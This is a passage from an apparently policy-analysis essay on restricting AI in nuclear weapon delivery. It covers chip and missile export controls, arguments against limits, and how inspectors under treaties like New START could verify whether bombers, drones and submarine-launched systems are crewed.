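Chip controls are poorly suited to restricting the computer inside the missile. If a recognition model takes 100 billion operations to examine one picture, and the missile examines 30 pictures a second, the computer must perform 3 trillion operations a second. At eight bits each, that is a total processing performance (TPP) of 24, and one H100 has about 660 times as much. Phones already have enough processing power for the task, and no government will stop the trade in phones.

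Training the model is a larger job, but still a small one by current standards. With a million pictures, 100 passes through them, and three times as many operations as a simple viewing, it takes

10¹¹ × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would finish the training in about 21 hours. The abandoned American control on model weights began at 10²⁶ operations, more than three million times as many as this training would need. These figures are round and assumed, and a demanding military model might need a hundred times more operations. One chip could still train that model in three months, and a threshold of 760 chips would be far too high to cover it.

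Field evidence also shows how hard it is to keep small electronics from determined buyers, even states under heavy sanctions such as Iran and North Korea. When Ukrainian intelligence officers took apart an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, they traced 40 of the 52 components they removed to American manufacturers. United Nations investigators found commercial electronics from several countries in the debris of a rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012.

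The chip controls may do much more to limit conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces than to slow autonomous delivery. Searching years of sonar recordings for submarines, or tracking mobile launchers across a continent by satellite, can take far more computing than guiding a missile. If the controls slow that work in China, they help American and Indian missile submarines survive.

Better software may also weaken the older controls on hardware. The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of precise gyroscopes, but a missile can use less precise ones if its software frequently and reliably calculates its position from sensor data. Hardware controls then delay missile programs less than they did when engineers had no substitute.

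### What denial has done to missile programmes

The reply to these objections is that a control can be useful without being airtight. A small programme has few engineers and little money, and each refusal sends it back to look for another supplier or to make the part itself. Let an attempt to buy a component take *t* months and fail with probability *f*. On average the state gets the component after

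*t* / (1 − *f*)

months. If it could build the component itself in *m* months, it will do that whenever building is quicker, so denial can never cost it more than *m* − *t*.

In a hypothetical case, each attempt to buy a component takes 6 months (*t*) and building it takes 36 (*m*). If half the attempts fail, buying takes 12 months on average, so the delay is only 6 months. If nine in ten fail, buying would take five years, so the state builds the component instead and the delay is 30 months. For free software, the failure rate (*f*) is zero and there is no delay. A state that already makes the component does not have to wait either.

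India's experience shows how long the delay can be. In the early 1990s it tried to buy rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from Russia. The United States imposed sanctions on both parties, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply only the engines. India first flew its own version successfully in January 2014, about twenty years later. But the engine was for launching satellites and is of little use in a missile. Over the same period India developed the Agni family of nuclear missiles, which burn solid fuel instead.

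The Condor II is a better example for supporters of controls. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked on this missile, which was meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. They relied heavily on European companies. Western governments tightened their controls after founding the MTCR. Egypt withdrew in 1989, and Argentina ended the programme in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. Losing suppliers hurt the project, but Argentina was also short of money, and its new government wanted better relations with Washington, so it is impossible to say how much the controls contributed.

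Suppliers outside the missile regime, however, replaced much of what Western companies would no longer provide. North Korea sold Scud-type missiles or their technology to Iran, Pakistan, Syria and others, and China supplied Pakistan with short-range ballistic missiles in the early 1990s. A supplier inside the regime can also start to work against it. Russia is a partner in the regime, but SIPRI finds clear evidence that North Korea exported arms to Russia in 2025 in breach of a United Nations embargo. Russia may therefore see little reason to deny North Korea guidance technology in return.

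The cases above support the claim that denying exports has delayed programmes that needed a part few countries made and that took years to copy, but has done less where an outside seller was available. This is more modest than the Congressional Research Service's description of the MTCR's standards as "widely regarded as effective", which is a statement about their reputation.

### Newcomers and established arsenals

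Export controls do very little to stop existing nuclear powers from putting unreliable software into their weapons. Russia built Poseidon and the Burevestnik cruise missile at home, and the United States and China develop their own guidance systems. Suppliers also make exceptions for allies. Britain's submarines carry American Trident missiles, and the United States has sold Category I drones to Britain and France.

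Export controls can slow newcomers more easily than established nuclear powers. A state without nuclear weapons has to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, build a warhead small enough to carry, and find an engine and airframe that can take it to the target. Suppliers watch all of these closely. The recognition software is probably the easiest part to get. Export controls therefore delay autonomous nuclear delivery mainly by delaying nuclear delivery of any kind. Pakistan and North Korea fall somewhere in between, since they already have warheads and missiles but still depend on foreign electronics.

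If such a state cannot buy tested guidance, it may field something cruder and less reliable. That risk would hardly justify selling safer guidance to a nuclear programme, but it is a drawback of denial, especially if the state is determined to deploy the weapon anyway.

Controls on finished aircraft could do more. Horowitz and colleagues feared that a small nuclear-armed state would buy a large drone to use as a cheap bomber. Doing so would save it years of work on the airframe, the engine and the flight software. The presumption of denial for Category I drones prevents such purchases if sellers apply it. But the United States now treats requests for these drones like requests for fighters, and outside experts name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of them, although the Emirates deny making or exporting any.

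## The case against any limit

Supporters of treaties, pledges and export controls all assume that less AI in nuclear delivery means less danger. Critics argue that some uncrewed or self-guiding weapons would make nuclear war less likely, that a limit would hurt only the states that obey it, and that better software makes weapons safer. Few writers oppose every limit, though, and most of those who make these arguments want some other restriction.

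### Weapons that let a government wait

A leader who receives a warning of nuclear attack can launch before the enemy's warheads land, or wait and risk losing his own. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is real, and *w* the share of his warheads that would still reach their targets if he waited (*s* × *p* in the earlier formula). Suppose he counts starting a war by mistake as a loss of 1, and losing his whole ability to retaliate as a loss of 1 too. Launching costs him 1 if the warning is false, and waiting costs him 1 − *w* if it is real. Launching looks better when

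*q*(1 − *w*) > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1 / (2 − *w*).

A leader who expects only 8 per cent of his warheads to get through launches once he thinks the warning is more than 52 per cent likely to be real. If he expects 90 per cent to get through, the threshold is 91 per cent. Stanislav Petrov later put the chance that the 1983 warning was real at 50 per cent. A leader with the same estimate would be close to launching in the first case and far from it in the second. No government reasons exactly like this, but the calculation shows how a weapon that is hard to find or stop could prevent a war without being fired.

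Soviet planners seem to have reasoned this way. According to former officers cited in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the Perimeter system was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to "use or lose" their missiles on an ambiguous warning. Moscow kept the system secret from Washington, which would have made little sense if the aim was to frighten the Americans. However, Perimeter automated command, so it supports the general argument but not the case for any particular delivery system.

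An uncrewed bomber could help in the same way by spending more time in the air. An aircraft that flies for *f* hours, then needs *g* hours of servicing, is in the air for *f* / (*f* + *g*) of the time. The flight times given earlier were 40 hours with a crew and 80 without. If both kinds of bomber needed 40 hours of servicing (an invented figure), a state with twelve bombers could keep eight in the air if they were uncrewed, but only six if they had crews. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that uncrewed platforms "may arguably enhance" stability for countries with few nuclear weapons. A state with one or two submarines would gain the most from a vessel that could stay at sea for months.

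Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a state fears losing its second-strike capability, the more risk it will accept from autonomy. Opponents of limits can argue that a ban would leave this fear in place, and that the government might turn to something worse, such as launching on warning or letting field commanders decide whether to launch.

The claim about fear is a prediction from theory, and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that the evidence to test such claims did not yet exist. The few known cases partly fit the prediction. The United States has secure missile submarines and has shown little interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers, while North Korea has a small, vulnerable force and is building nuclear drones. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals but is building the most exotic weapons, so it fits only if its leaders feel much less secure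 than one would expect from the size of their arsenal.

### What Russia says it fears

Putin presented Poseidon and Burevestnik in March 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Arms Control Association reports. The 1972 treaty had limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, and Washington announced its withdrawal in 2001. Putin has also cited NATO's eastward enlargement, according to Business Day's *Putin keen to show Russia remains a major military power* (2025). His latest concern is Golden Dome, the missile defence programme the United States announced in 2025. That September, he said its interceptors in space "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo", as quoted in CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*.

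AP's *U.S. Envoy Warns China 'Looking at' New Nuclear Technologies* notes that Washington has long said it designed its existing defences to stop North Korean missiles, not Russian ones. But even a small defence can worry a large nuclear power, because after a first strike the defence would face only the warheads that survived. Suppose Russia has 1,500 warheads and the United States has 100 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. If Russia fires all its warheads, 1,400 get through, but if an American attack has left it with 150, only 50 do. Horowitz and colleagues say Russian leaders fear the combination of missile defence and long-range conventional strikes.

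Poseidon and Burevestnik would avoid interceptors built to hit warheads in space. Burevestnik would also appear late on radar. CSIS estimates that a typical ground radar detects a low-flying cruise missile at about 40 km. Even a subsonic missile could reach the radar just over two minutes later, while a ballistic missile attack gives up to half an hour of warning.

The best reply is that Russia can retaliate without either weapon. CSIS expects Golden Dome to protect selected places and leave most Russian missiles able to get through. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, also write that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to strike back. Poseidon cannot reach inland command centres or missile fields, so Horowitz and colleagues think it adds only marginally to Russia's deterrent. It would add more against an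 enemy whose important targets were mostly on the coast. Burevestnik is large and subsonic, and satellites may see its booster rockets at launch. A defender who manages to track it can shoot it down, as defenders have done with many cruise missiles in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea.

Russia's account of its motives is also open to doubt. In 2001 Putin said the American withdrawal "does not pose a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation", because Russia could already overcome missile defences. He also warned that year that Russia would respond with non-ballistic nuclear delivery systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). He may have meant both, if he expected new weapons to remove the threat. In the 2018 speech he told other governments, "Nobody wanted to talk to us. Now listen to us", according to WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be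 intercepted* (2018). Hecla and Kemp call the two systems "prestige weapons", and CSIS thinks the October 2025 test was partly meant to discourage Washington from sending Tomahawk cruise missiles to Ukraine. These mixed motives weaken Russia's claim to need the weapons, but they don't refute the argument, because a weapon built for prestige can still protect Russia's ability to retaliate.

A more serious problem is that Burevestnik may not survive a first strike. The Arms Control Association reports that in September 2024 an analyst of satellite images found a possible launch site beside a warhead store near Vologda, nearly 500 km from Moscow. An enemy would target such a site early. The missile would then improve Russia's chance of getting through defences, *p*, but not the share of its force that survives, *s*. Mobile launchers would solve this, and Russian state media say that the launchers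 of two existing missiles could carry Burevestnik if modified.

Otherwise Russia would have to launch the missile during a crisis and keep it in the air. Hecla and Kemp compare this with sending mobile missiles out of their garrisons, which may deter an opponent or look like preparation for an attack. The opponent would not know where the missile was heading or when it would arrive. Russia could wait longer, because more of its force would get through, but the opponent would have more reason to believe that an attack had begun. Hecla and Kemp judge the effect on stability ambiguous, which seems right. They also expect radiation damage and worn parts to limit flights to tens or hundreds of hours, too short for a standing patrol.

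This argument is strongest against a platform rule that covers one-way weapons and against a limit on endurance, since both would remove the weapons that are hardest to find or stop. It counts a little against the software rule. According to Hecla and Kemp, people close to the Russian armed forces have hinted that Burevestnik can change its own route when it meets defences. Machine learning might make it better at that. The argument does not count against the targeting rule, because cities and ports do not move, or against the launch-order rule, because a government whose forces are secure can wait for a human decision.

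Anyone who accepts the argument also has a reason to support the stand-off rule. The rule would protect the ability to retaliate by keeping drones away from existing missile submarines, without requiring a new nuclear weapon in the air or at sea.

### Who loses under a limit

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the competitive case for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They begin with what arms control requires, which is something that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. AI is a general capability, they argue. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and nothing that an inspector could count would have changed. States really compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity, and the civilian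 economy needs all of these too. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote this part of their article.)

Opponents of any limit also argue that a treaty would favor China. They say American courts and agencies would enforce it at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could sign it and ignore it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if the United States slowed down.

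Suppose one state is three years ahead of another and both agree to stop work for five years. If the trailing state secretly continues at full speed, it ends up two years ahead. If it can hide only half its normal effort, it gains two and a half years and is still six months behind. If both states comply, the leader keeps its three-year lead. A limit therefore helps the trailing state only if that state cheats, or if the treaty sets a ceiling that the leader has already reached and the trailing state has not. Dodge and Hochberg treat cheating and slowing the leader as separate Chinese motives, but under a complete halt, slowing the leader helps China only if China cheats.

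Their article is about AI in general, and the argument is much weaker when the limit covers nuclear delivery. A 20-metre nuclear torpedo has no civilian use, and a navy can count its own torpedoes, though a rival might not be able to. The United States is also not always ahead. It has no nuclear-powered torpedo or cruise missile to give up in a ban, and if Russia cheated, the United States would be no worse off than it is today. Most states would also give up little under the platform rule if Horowitz is right that they are unlikely to build uncrewed nuclear systems that weaken their own control, though he admits that Russia is "a large caveat".

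China is the harder case, because it may be preparing such weapons without deploying them. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, told AP that Ambassador Wood was the only American official he had heard say that China was looking at systems of this kind. But he did not find it surprising, and he said China had long had a habit of developing weapons without deploying them. Hecla and Kemp add that most recent papers on uncrewed nuclear-powered aircraft come from China, though all those since 2018 report calculations, not experiments. A ban on deployment would leave such designs legal. If the treaty collapsed, a state that had kept its engineers working on them could field a weapon years before one that had not. This is a real disadvantage of obeying the ban, but a state could reduce it by continuing the permitted research.

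Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's armed forces after the First World War. Germany broke the limits and, by their account, the other governments knew and did nothing. Better counting would not have solved the problem, because those governments lacked the will to act. A state can also leave a treaty lawfully, as the United States did when it decided that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty no longer served it and withdrew on six months' notice.

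Dodge and Hochberg instead want strict American and allied export controls on chips, software and skilled people, so their argument counts against treaties but not against export controls. But such controls, like treaties, mainly constrain those who comply. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with lying about where servers containing restricted chips would go, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. They think well-enforced controls might preserve the Western advantage for close to ten years, but that without enforcement it would disappear much sooner.

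Some opponents of limits conclude that the United States must go as fast as it can to stay ahead in military AI. For nuclear forces, this advice conflicts with the argument that secure retaliation keeps the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that as AI makes it easier to find and destroy nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state has to assume a growing risk of losing its own. If frightened states accept riskier autonomy, as Horowitz and colleagues predict, an American lead in finding submarines and mobile launchers would encourage Russia and China to build the uncrewed weapons that worry Washington. It is therefore hard to defend the argument about retaliation while also holding that the United States should seek the power to escalate further than its rivals dare.

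The competitive argument is strongest against the software rule, because nobody can count a trained network and a state that obeyed would give up performance that a rival might keep. It also applies to the targeting rule, because software determines whether a weapon can choose a target. A stand-off rule would most disadvantage whichever navy is best at hunting submarines, probably the American one. The argument is much weaker against the platform rule and a limit on endurance, because they apply to hardware. It is also weak against the launch-order rule, because a state that secretly broke it would mainly gain a machine that could start a war without its leaders deciding to.

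### Smaller warheads and safer weapons

The link between accuracy and warheads is well established. Let *c* be the distance from the target within which half of a missile's warheads land, and *r* the distance at which one explosion destroys the target. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead succeeds is

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

If *r* and *c* are equal, *P* is 50 per cent. If better guidance halves *c*, *P* rises to 94 per cent, which would previously have taken four warheads. A planner could instead keep *P* at 50 per cent and use a smaller warhead. Since *r* grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, half the *r* requires only an eighth of the yield. A smaller explosion kills fewer people around the target and produces less fallout.

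History supports the claim about size. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960, although the number of warheads kept rising until 1967. More recently, the United States fitted its B61 bomb with a guided tail, and the new version has a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons, compared with about 360 for one of the versions it replaces. The tail steers with inertial instruments, however, so the bomb shows that greater accuracy can allow a lower yield but is not evidence about machine learning.

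It is much more doubtful that accuracy leads to fewer warheads. Serim (2025) claims in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* that AI-enabled drones would let states deploy fewer warheads and delivery systems, but she offers no data. In the 1970s American missiles became more accurate and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, partly because each missile could now carry several and partly because accurate warheads made Soviet silos worth attacking. The large reductions came later, with treaties and the end of the cold war. Machine learning would help most against moving targets, so it might give planners more targets for their warheads. Serim herself is uncertain whether such drones would be reliable in nuclear operations, and she calls for strong international rules.

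Greater accuracy also brings back the fear of a disarming strike. If an enemy aimed one warhead at each of 100 silos, about 50 silos would survive at the old accuracy and about six at the new. The attacker would have a smaller and cleaner arsenal, but the defender would have a strong reason to launch on warning.

Mobile launchers are harder to hit than silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe a system in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones add coverage. Between passes, a truck at 50 km/h can travel 20 km. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI would close that gap, because an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, despite decoys and jamming, and a single missed weapon could destroy a city. If they are right, accurate weapons are a greater danger to states that rely on silos than to states that keep their missiles moving.

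The best evidence that software improves safety comes from airlines. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* credits modern cockpit displays, flight computers and satellite navigation with greatly reducing crashes into the ground. It also credits software that keeps pilots within safe limits with reducing losses of control. These are older rule-based systems, which engineers have refined over millions of flights with a crew aboard. Nuclear missiles almost never fly, so there is little chance to refine their software in the same way. Software can also fail in every aircraft at once. In 2007 a fault disabled the navigation and part of the fuel and communications systems of a group of F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. An uncrewed bomber could have done this only if someone had programmed it to.

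The claim that AI diagnostics make delivery systems safer is plausible but untested. A program that finds a failing valve in a missile could prevent an accident, but no nuclear-armed state seems to have published figures showing that this has happened. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, say that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, if states implement it properly. They mainly discuss command and control, which none of the rules on delivery systems would restrict.

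These benefits give a state a reason to reject a complete ban on AI, but they are a weaker reason to reject the narrower rules. The software rule covers only guidance and targeting, so it would permit all the diagnostics. It would prevent accuracy gains only where machine learning outperforms missiles' existing guidance, which is probably rare for fixed targets. Under the targeting rule, a state would give up some accuracy against moving targets. The launch-order, platform and stand-off rules would not require it to give up any accuracy, since a crewed bomber can carry an accurate bomb.

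Opponents of the software rule can also object that a permanent ban on machine learning in guidance, written while the software is still unreliable, might keep it out of weapons long after it had become safer than what it would replace. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much and then, after some failures, too little, even while it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. But Horowitz also thinks the danger is greatest at the start of the cycle, when armed forces may field software they trust too much. A software rule that expired after ten years unless its members renewed it would cover those early years and let governments reconsider once they had evidence from conventional weapons.

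## Whether inspectors could tell a crewed platform from an uncrewed one

A platform rule would forbid nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, ships and submarines. A government checking compliance would need to know whether a craft carries a nuclear weapon and whether it can operate with nobody aboard. American and Russian inspectors have long checked for weapons, but they never had to check for a crew.

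New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic forces, was in force from 2011 to 2026 and was written on the assumption that bombers had crews. It defined an aircraft as a "manned machine", according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate. The treaty's definition of a heavy bomber depended on its definition of an aircraft, so the limits would not have covered an uncrewed bomber. Such a bomber would not have counted as a cruise missile either, because the analysis treats remotely piloted airplanes as a separate category.

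CNAS proposes that the United States and China keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, but says it is hard to verify whether such a craft carries one, or whether it is operating autonomously or by remote control. However, CNAS is mainly concerned with ships and aircraft that meet in international waters and airspace, and inspectors with access to a base could learn more.

### The tools of nuclear arms control

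National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors a state uses to check another's compliance. New START forbade each side to blind or jam the other's sensors, or to hide weapons in ways that impeded checking. A country could scrap a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two, but it then had to leave the pieces in the open for 60 days so that satellites could see them.

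Satellite pictures are easier to interpret alongside a list of what should be there, so the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical features of their missiles, launchers and heavy bombers, with a unique identifier for each missile and bomber. They kept the list current by notifying each other of changes. Each country had five days to report removing a missile from its launcher, and gave 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. The United States also notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

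At an exhibition, one side showed the other a new type of weapon, or the first converted example of an existing type. Inspectors recorded the features that would let them recognise others like it later.

On-site inspections checked whether the declared data were true. For an air base, a team of up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and named the base it wanted to see. Within an hour of that, the host had to restrict the movement of bombers there and stop work on their weapons, and within 24 hours it had to bring the team to the base. The host told the inspectors how many bombers were present, where the absent ones were and how many nuclear weapons each bomber carried. The inspectors chose up to three bombers to examine and had up to 30 hours at the base. They could take measurements and read identifiers, but only the host's staff could take photographs.

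Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that the inspections would also deter cheating because each side would know the other could find discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. This deterrent effect depends on short notice, because inspectors who take a day to arrive are unlikely to catch a violation that a state can undo within a day.

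Telemetry is the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Under New START the two sides exchanged recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year. The exchange covered only ballistic missiles. A future treaty could extend it to bomber tests, but a recording of steady flight might look much the same whether a pilot or an autopilot was in control.

### New START's inspections and their end

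Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to sites with both deployed and non-deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Both countries used all 18 in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By October of the second year the United States had carried out 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. By then the two countries had completed 328, four more than their combined quota for nine years.

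The American quota had to cover 35 Russian sites, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates. On average, a site could therefore expect a visit every

35 / 18 ≈ 1.9 years.

Under START I, the 1991 treaty, 28 inspections a year covered 70 sites, an average of one visit per site every 2.5 years. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American officer, said New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility. That is right only if each Type One inspection, the kind made at bases with deployed weapons, counts as two because it did the work of two older inspections. These bases probably had more visits than the average site, since ten of New START's 18 yearly inspections were Type One. But each side could make a second Type One visit to only two bases a year, and a base that had received its second could expect no more of them until the next treaty year.

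In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START. The suspension ended Russia's data exchanges. No inspector had visited since 2020, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to the suspension. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A month earlier, the State Department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the treaty's limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Intelligence alone can therefore support a rough estimate of how many large missiles and bombers a country has, but it is much less useful for establishing what is inside them.

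Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that American and Russian negotiators agreed on the need for new talks the week the pact expired. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Inspectors checking whether platforms were crewed would therefore have no existing treaty to work under.

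### Observable differences and the B-1B

Negotiators have often had to distinguish between two versions of the same aircraft because a treaty limited only one of them. In SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, they used "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. For example, the Soviet Union had 31 tankers based on a bomber design, and it agreed to give them features showing that they could not do a bomber's job.

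A difference that limits what an aircraft can do is better evidence than a mark that only identifies it. The United States fitted rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage on B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them, but a bomber without the fairings could still have carried the missiles. An aircraft with no bomb bay cannot carry bombs internally, so inspectors would not have to rely on its owner's word.

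New START relied less on satellites. It required nuclear and non-nuclear bombers of the same type to be "distinguishable", but the difference only had to be visible to inspectors during a visit, not from space. This made conversions cheaper and less conspicuous, but impossible to check without inspectors.

The B-1B, an American bomber, entered service in the 1980s with a nuclear role. The United States later wanted to keep it for conventional missions without counting it toward treaty limits. Technicians welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for the pylons that would have held nuclear cruise missiles. They also removed the cable connectors in the weapons bays that would have carried arming signals to nuclear weapons. In the first year of New START, the Air Force showed the result to Russian inspectors. Once the Air Force had converted every B-1B, the type no longer counted toward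 the limits, but Russia kept the right to inspect up to three aircraft once a year at either of two bases.

The B-1B is a good precedent because inspectors could check metal and wiring without seeing a nuclear weapon. It is less helpful for checking whether a platform has a crew, because the conversion left the crew in place. Russia was harder to satisfy about some other American conversions, and complained for years that it could not confirm that 41 converted B-52H bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons. A conversion is convincing only if the other side believes it would be slow and difficult to reverse.

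Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, make a similar point about AI. A "smart" vehicle can look the same as a "dumb" one, and a state can change the software after the inspectors leave. They suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. By that standard, it makes sense to regulate whether an aircraft has a cockpit, but not whether it can fly with the cockpit empty.

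### A bomber that can fly with or without a crew

The American B-21 is the hardest case, because its design allows it to fly with or without a crew. Satellite images could show how many bombers there are, where they are based, and that each has a cockpit. They would rarely show whether anyone was inside, since crews can board in a hangar. A very long flight would be a clue, because the longest B-2 mission lasted just over 44 hours and a bomber that stayed up for 80 would probably be uncrewed.

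An inspector at the base could look into the cockpit and find seats, oxygen lines and working controls. These would show that a crew can fly the bomber, but not that it needs a crew. Crewed bombers already have autopilots, sensors and radio links, so uncrewed flight might require little more than extra software.

Getting close to the warheads would also not show inspectors whether a bomber would fly with a crew. When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, neither kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. Inspectors would therefore find parked aircraft with empty weapons bays and empty seats whether or not the country was cheating, because the violation would begin only when an armed bomber took off with nobody aboard.

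If engineers had designed a platform to operate with or without a crew, switching between the two modes might take minutes. The next inspection might be a year away, and even after the inspectors had named the base, the host would have up to 24 hours to switch back. During that period, New START restricted work on a bomber's weapons but not on its flight computers.

The B-1B's missing connectors suggest a partial solution. A treaty could require the signal that arms a nuclear weapon to pass through a hand-operated cockpit switch that is not connected to the flight computer. An uncrewed bomber could then carry a nuclear weapon but not arm it. Inspectors could trace the cable, and rewiring a fleet would take much longer than loading new software. But the switch would not prevent an uncrewed bomber from crashing with a nuclear weapon aboard, and much of the case for a platform rule rests on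 that danger.

Such an inspection would also expose part of the arming circuit, and an opponent who understood the circuit might find a way to block it. The bomber's stealthy shape is probably a smaller obstacle. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the United States showed its B-2A stealth bomber to Russian inspectors in New START's first year. But the host of an exhibition can choose what to uncover, and inspectors who traced a cable through a B-21 would see much more of the aircraft.

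Negotiators could avoid the need to inspect wiring by counting any aircraft with a cockpit as crewed. Satellites could then do most of the checking, but the B-21 could fly nuclear missions without a crew and still comply. If negotiators instead counted any aircraft that could fly without a crew as uncrewed, the United States would have to give up the B-21's nuclear role or convince Russia that it had removed the uncrewed option. The second rule would be stricter but far harder to verify.

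### A large underwater drone inside a submarine

With a drone like Russia's Poseidon, the lack of a crew would be obvious to anyone who could examine it. The hard part would be finding the drone and establishing what it carries. (Whether New START covered Poseidon at all was itself in dispute.)

Satellite images can show the submarine in port or while a shipyard is building or refitting it. Poseidon is about 20 metres long, so images might also show a crew loading one in the open, but the navy could prevent that by loading under a roof. Satellite images can't show the submarine after it dives.

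An inspector at the base could measure the launch tubes. Most heavyweight torpedoes are 53 centimetres wide, but Poseidon may be two metres wide, so a tube large enough for it would be a functional difference of the kind SALT II used. Fitting such tubes to an existing submarine would mean cutting into the hull in a dry dock. The work would probably take many months, long enough for satellites and inspectors to detect it.

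New START contains a precedent for inspecting launch tubes. The United States had converted four submarines from carrying ballistic missiles to carrying cruise missiles. It agreed to show each of them to Russia and to allow up to six later inspections, with no more than two for any one submarine. The inspectors would confirm that the tubes still could not launch ballistic missiles. Inspectors could check a ban on very wide drone tubes in much the same way.

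A ban on only nuclear drones would be much harder to check, because a wide tube could also launch a survey drone or a decoy. An inspector would have to get close to the warhead with a radiation detector. Under New START, inspectors could use detectors to confirm the host's claim that an object on a missile was non-nuclear. Once Poseidon's reactor has run, its radiation could mask the warhead's, so the inspector might have to ask the crew to remove the nose section.

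The navy could replace a conventional drone with a nuclear one during a short stay in port. Even if inspectors came every year, they would examine only the submarines at the base that day. They could not infer from a clean result what a submarine would carry on its next patrol.

An inspection near the drone would expose the reactor, the size of the warhead section and perhaps the equipment that keeps the submarine quiet. A navy has good reason to keep that equipment secret, since a submarine survives by not being heard. An inspector can look into a ballistic missile tube from the deck, because its hatch opens on the top of the hull, but would probably have to go inside the submarine to see a drone tube in the bow. Measuring the tubes from outside in a dry dock would reveal less, which is another reason to limit the tubes rather than the drones.

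### A dual-capable uncrewed aircraft

Suppose a state builds an uncrewed aircraft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional bomb. A good satellite picture would show that it has no cockpit. Inspectors would therefore only need to establish whether the aircraft was equipped for nuclear weapons, and the B-1B's conversion shows how they could do it. The owner would remove the nuclear connectors and attachment points from every aircraft of the type, show the result at an exhibition and let inspectors look into a few weapons bays on each visit.

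Rules about where aircraft are based would let satellites do more of the verification. New START barred each side from basing nuclear and conventional heavy bombers together unless both agreed, and they agreed to allow it for aircraft of the same type. A platform rule could bar uncrewed strike aircraft from any base that stores nuclear weapons. A satellite might then spot a violation before an inspector arrived, though an aircraft could still fly to a distant store and load weapons there within hours.

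An inspector near the warhead could check that the bombs on or beside an aircraft were conventional, which would be useful in a crisis. In peacetime the bays would normally be empty, so the inspector would learn more from the wiring.

The time a state would need to restore the nuclear equipment depends on how its engineers had removed it. If *n* aircraft each need *d* days of work, and *k* teams work in parallel, the whole fleet takes

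*T* = *nd* / *k*

days. In an invented example, a state has 40 aircraft and two teams. If each team only has to plug in a connector and test it, which takes three days, the fleet is ready in 60 days. If the original conversion involved welding and cutting, and reversing it takes 30 days per aircraft, the fleet needs 600 days. At New START's average rate, a site would receive a visit about every 710 days. A state that started work just after an inspection might finish either job unseen, but the slower one would leave it exposed to a surprise visit for ten times as long. A treaty should therefore insist on welding and cutting, as the Americans did with the B-1B's pylon attachments, and should not accept the removal of connectors alone.

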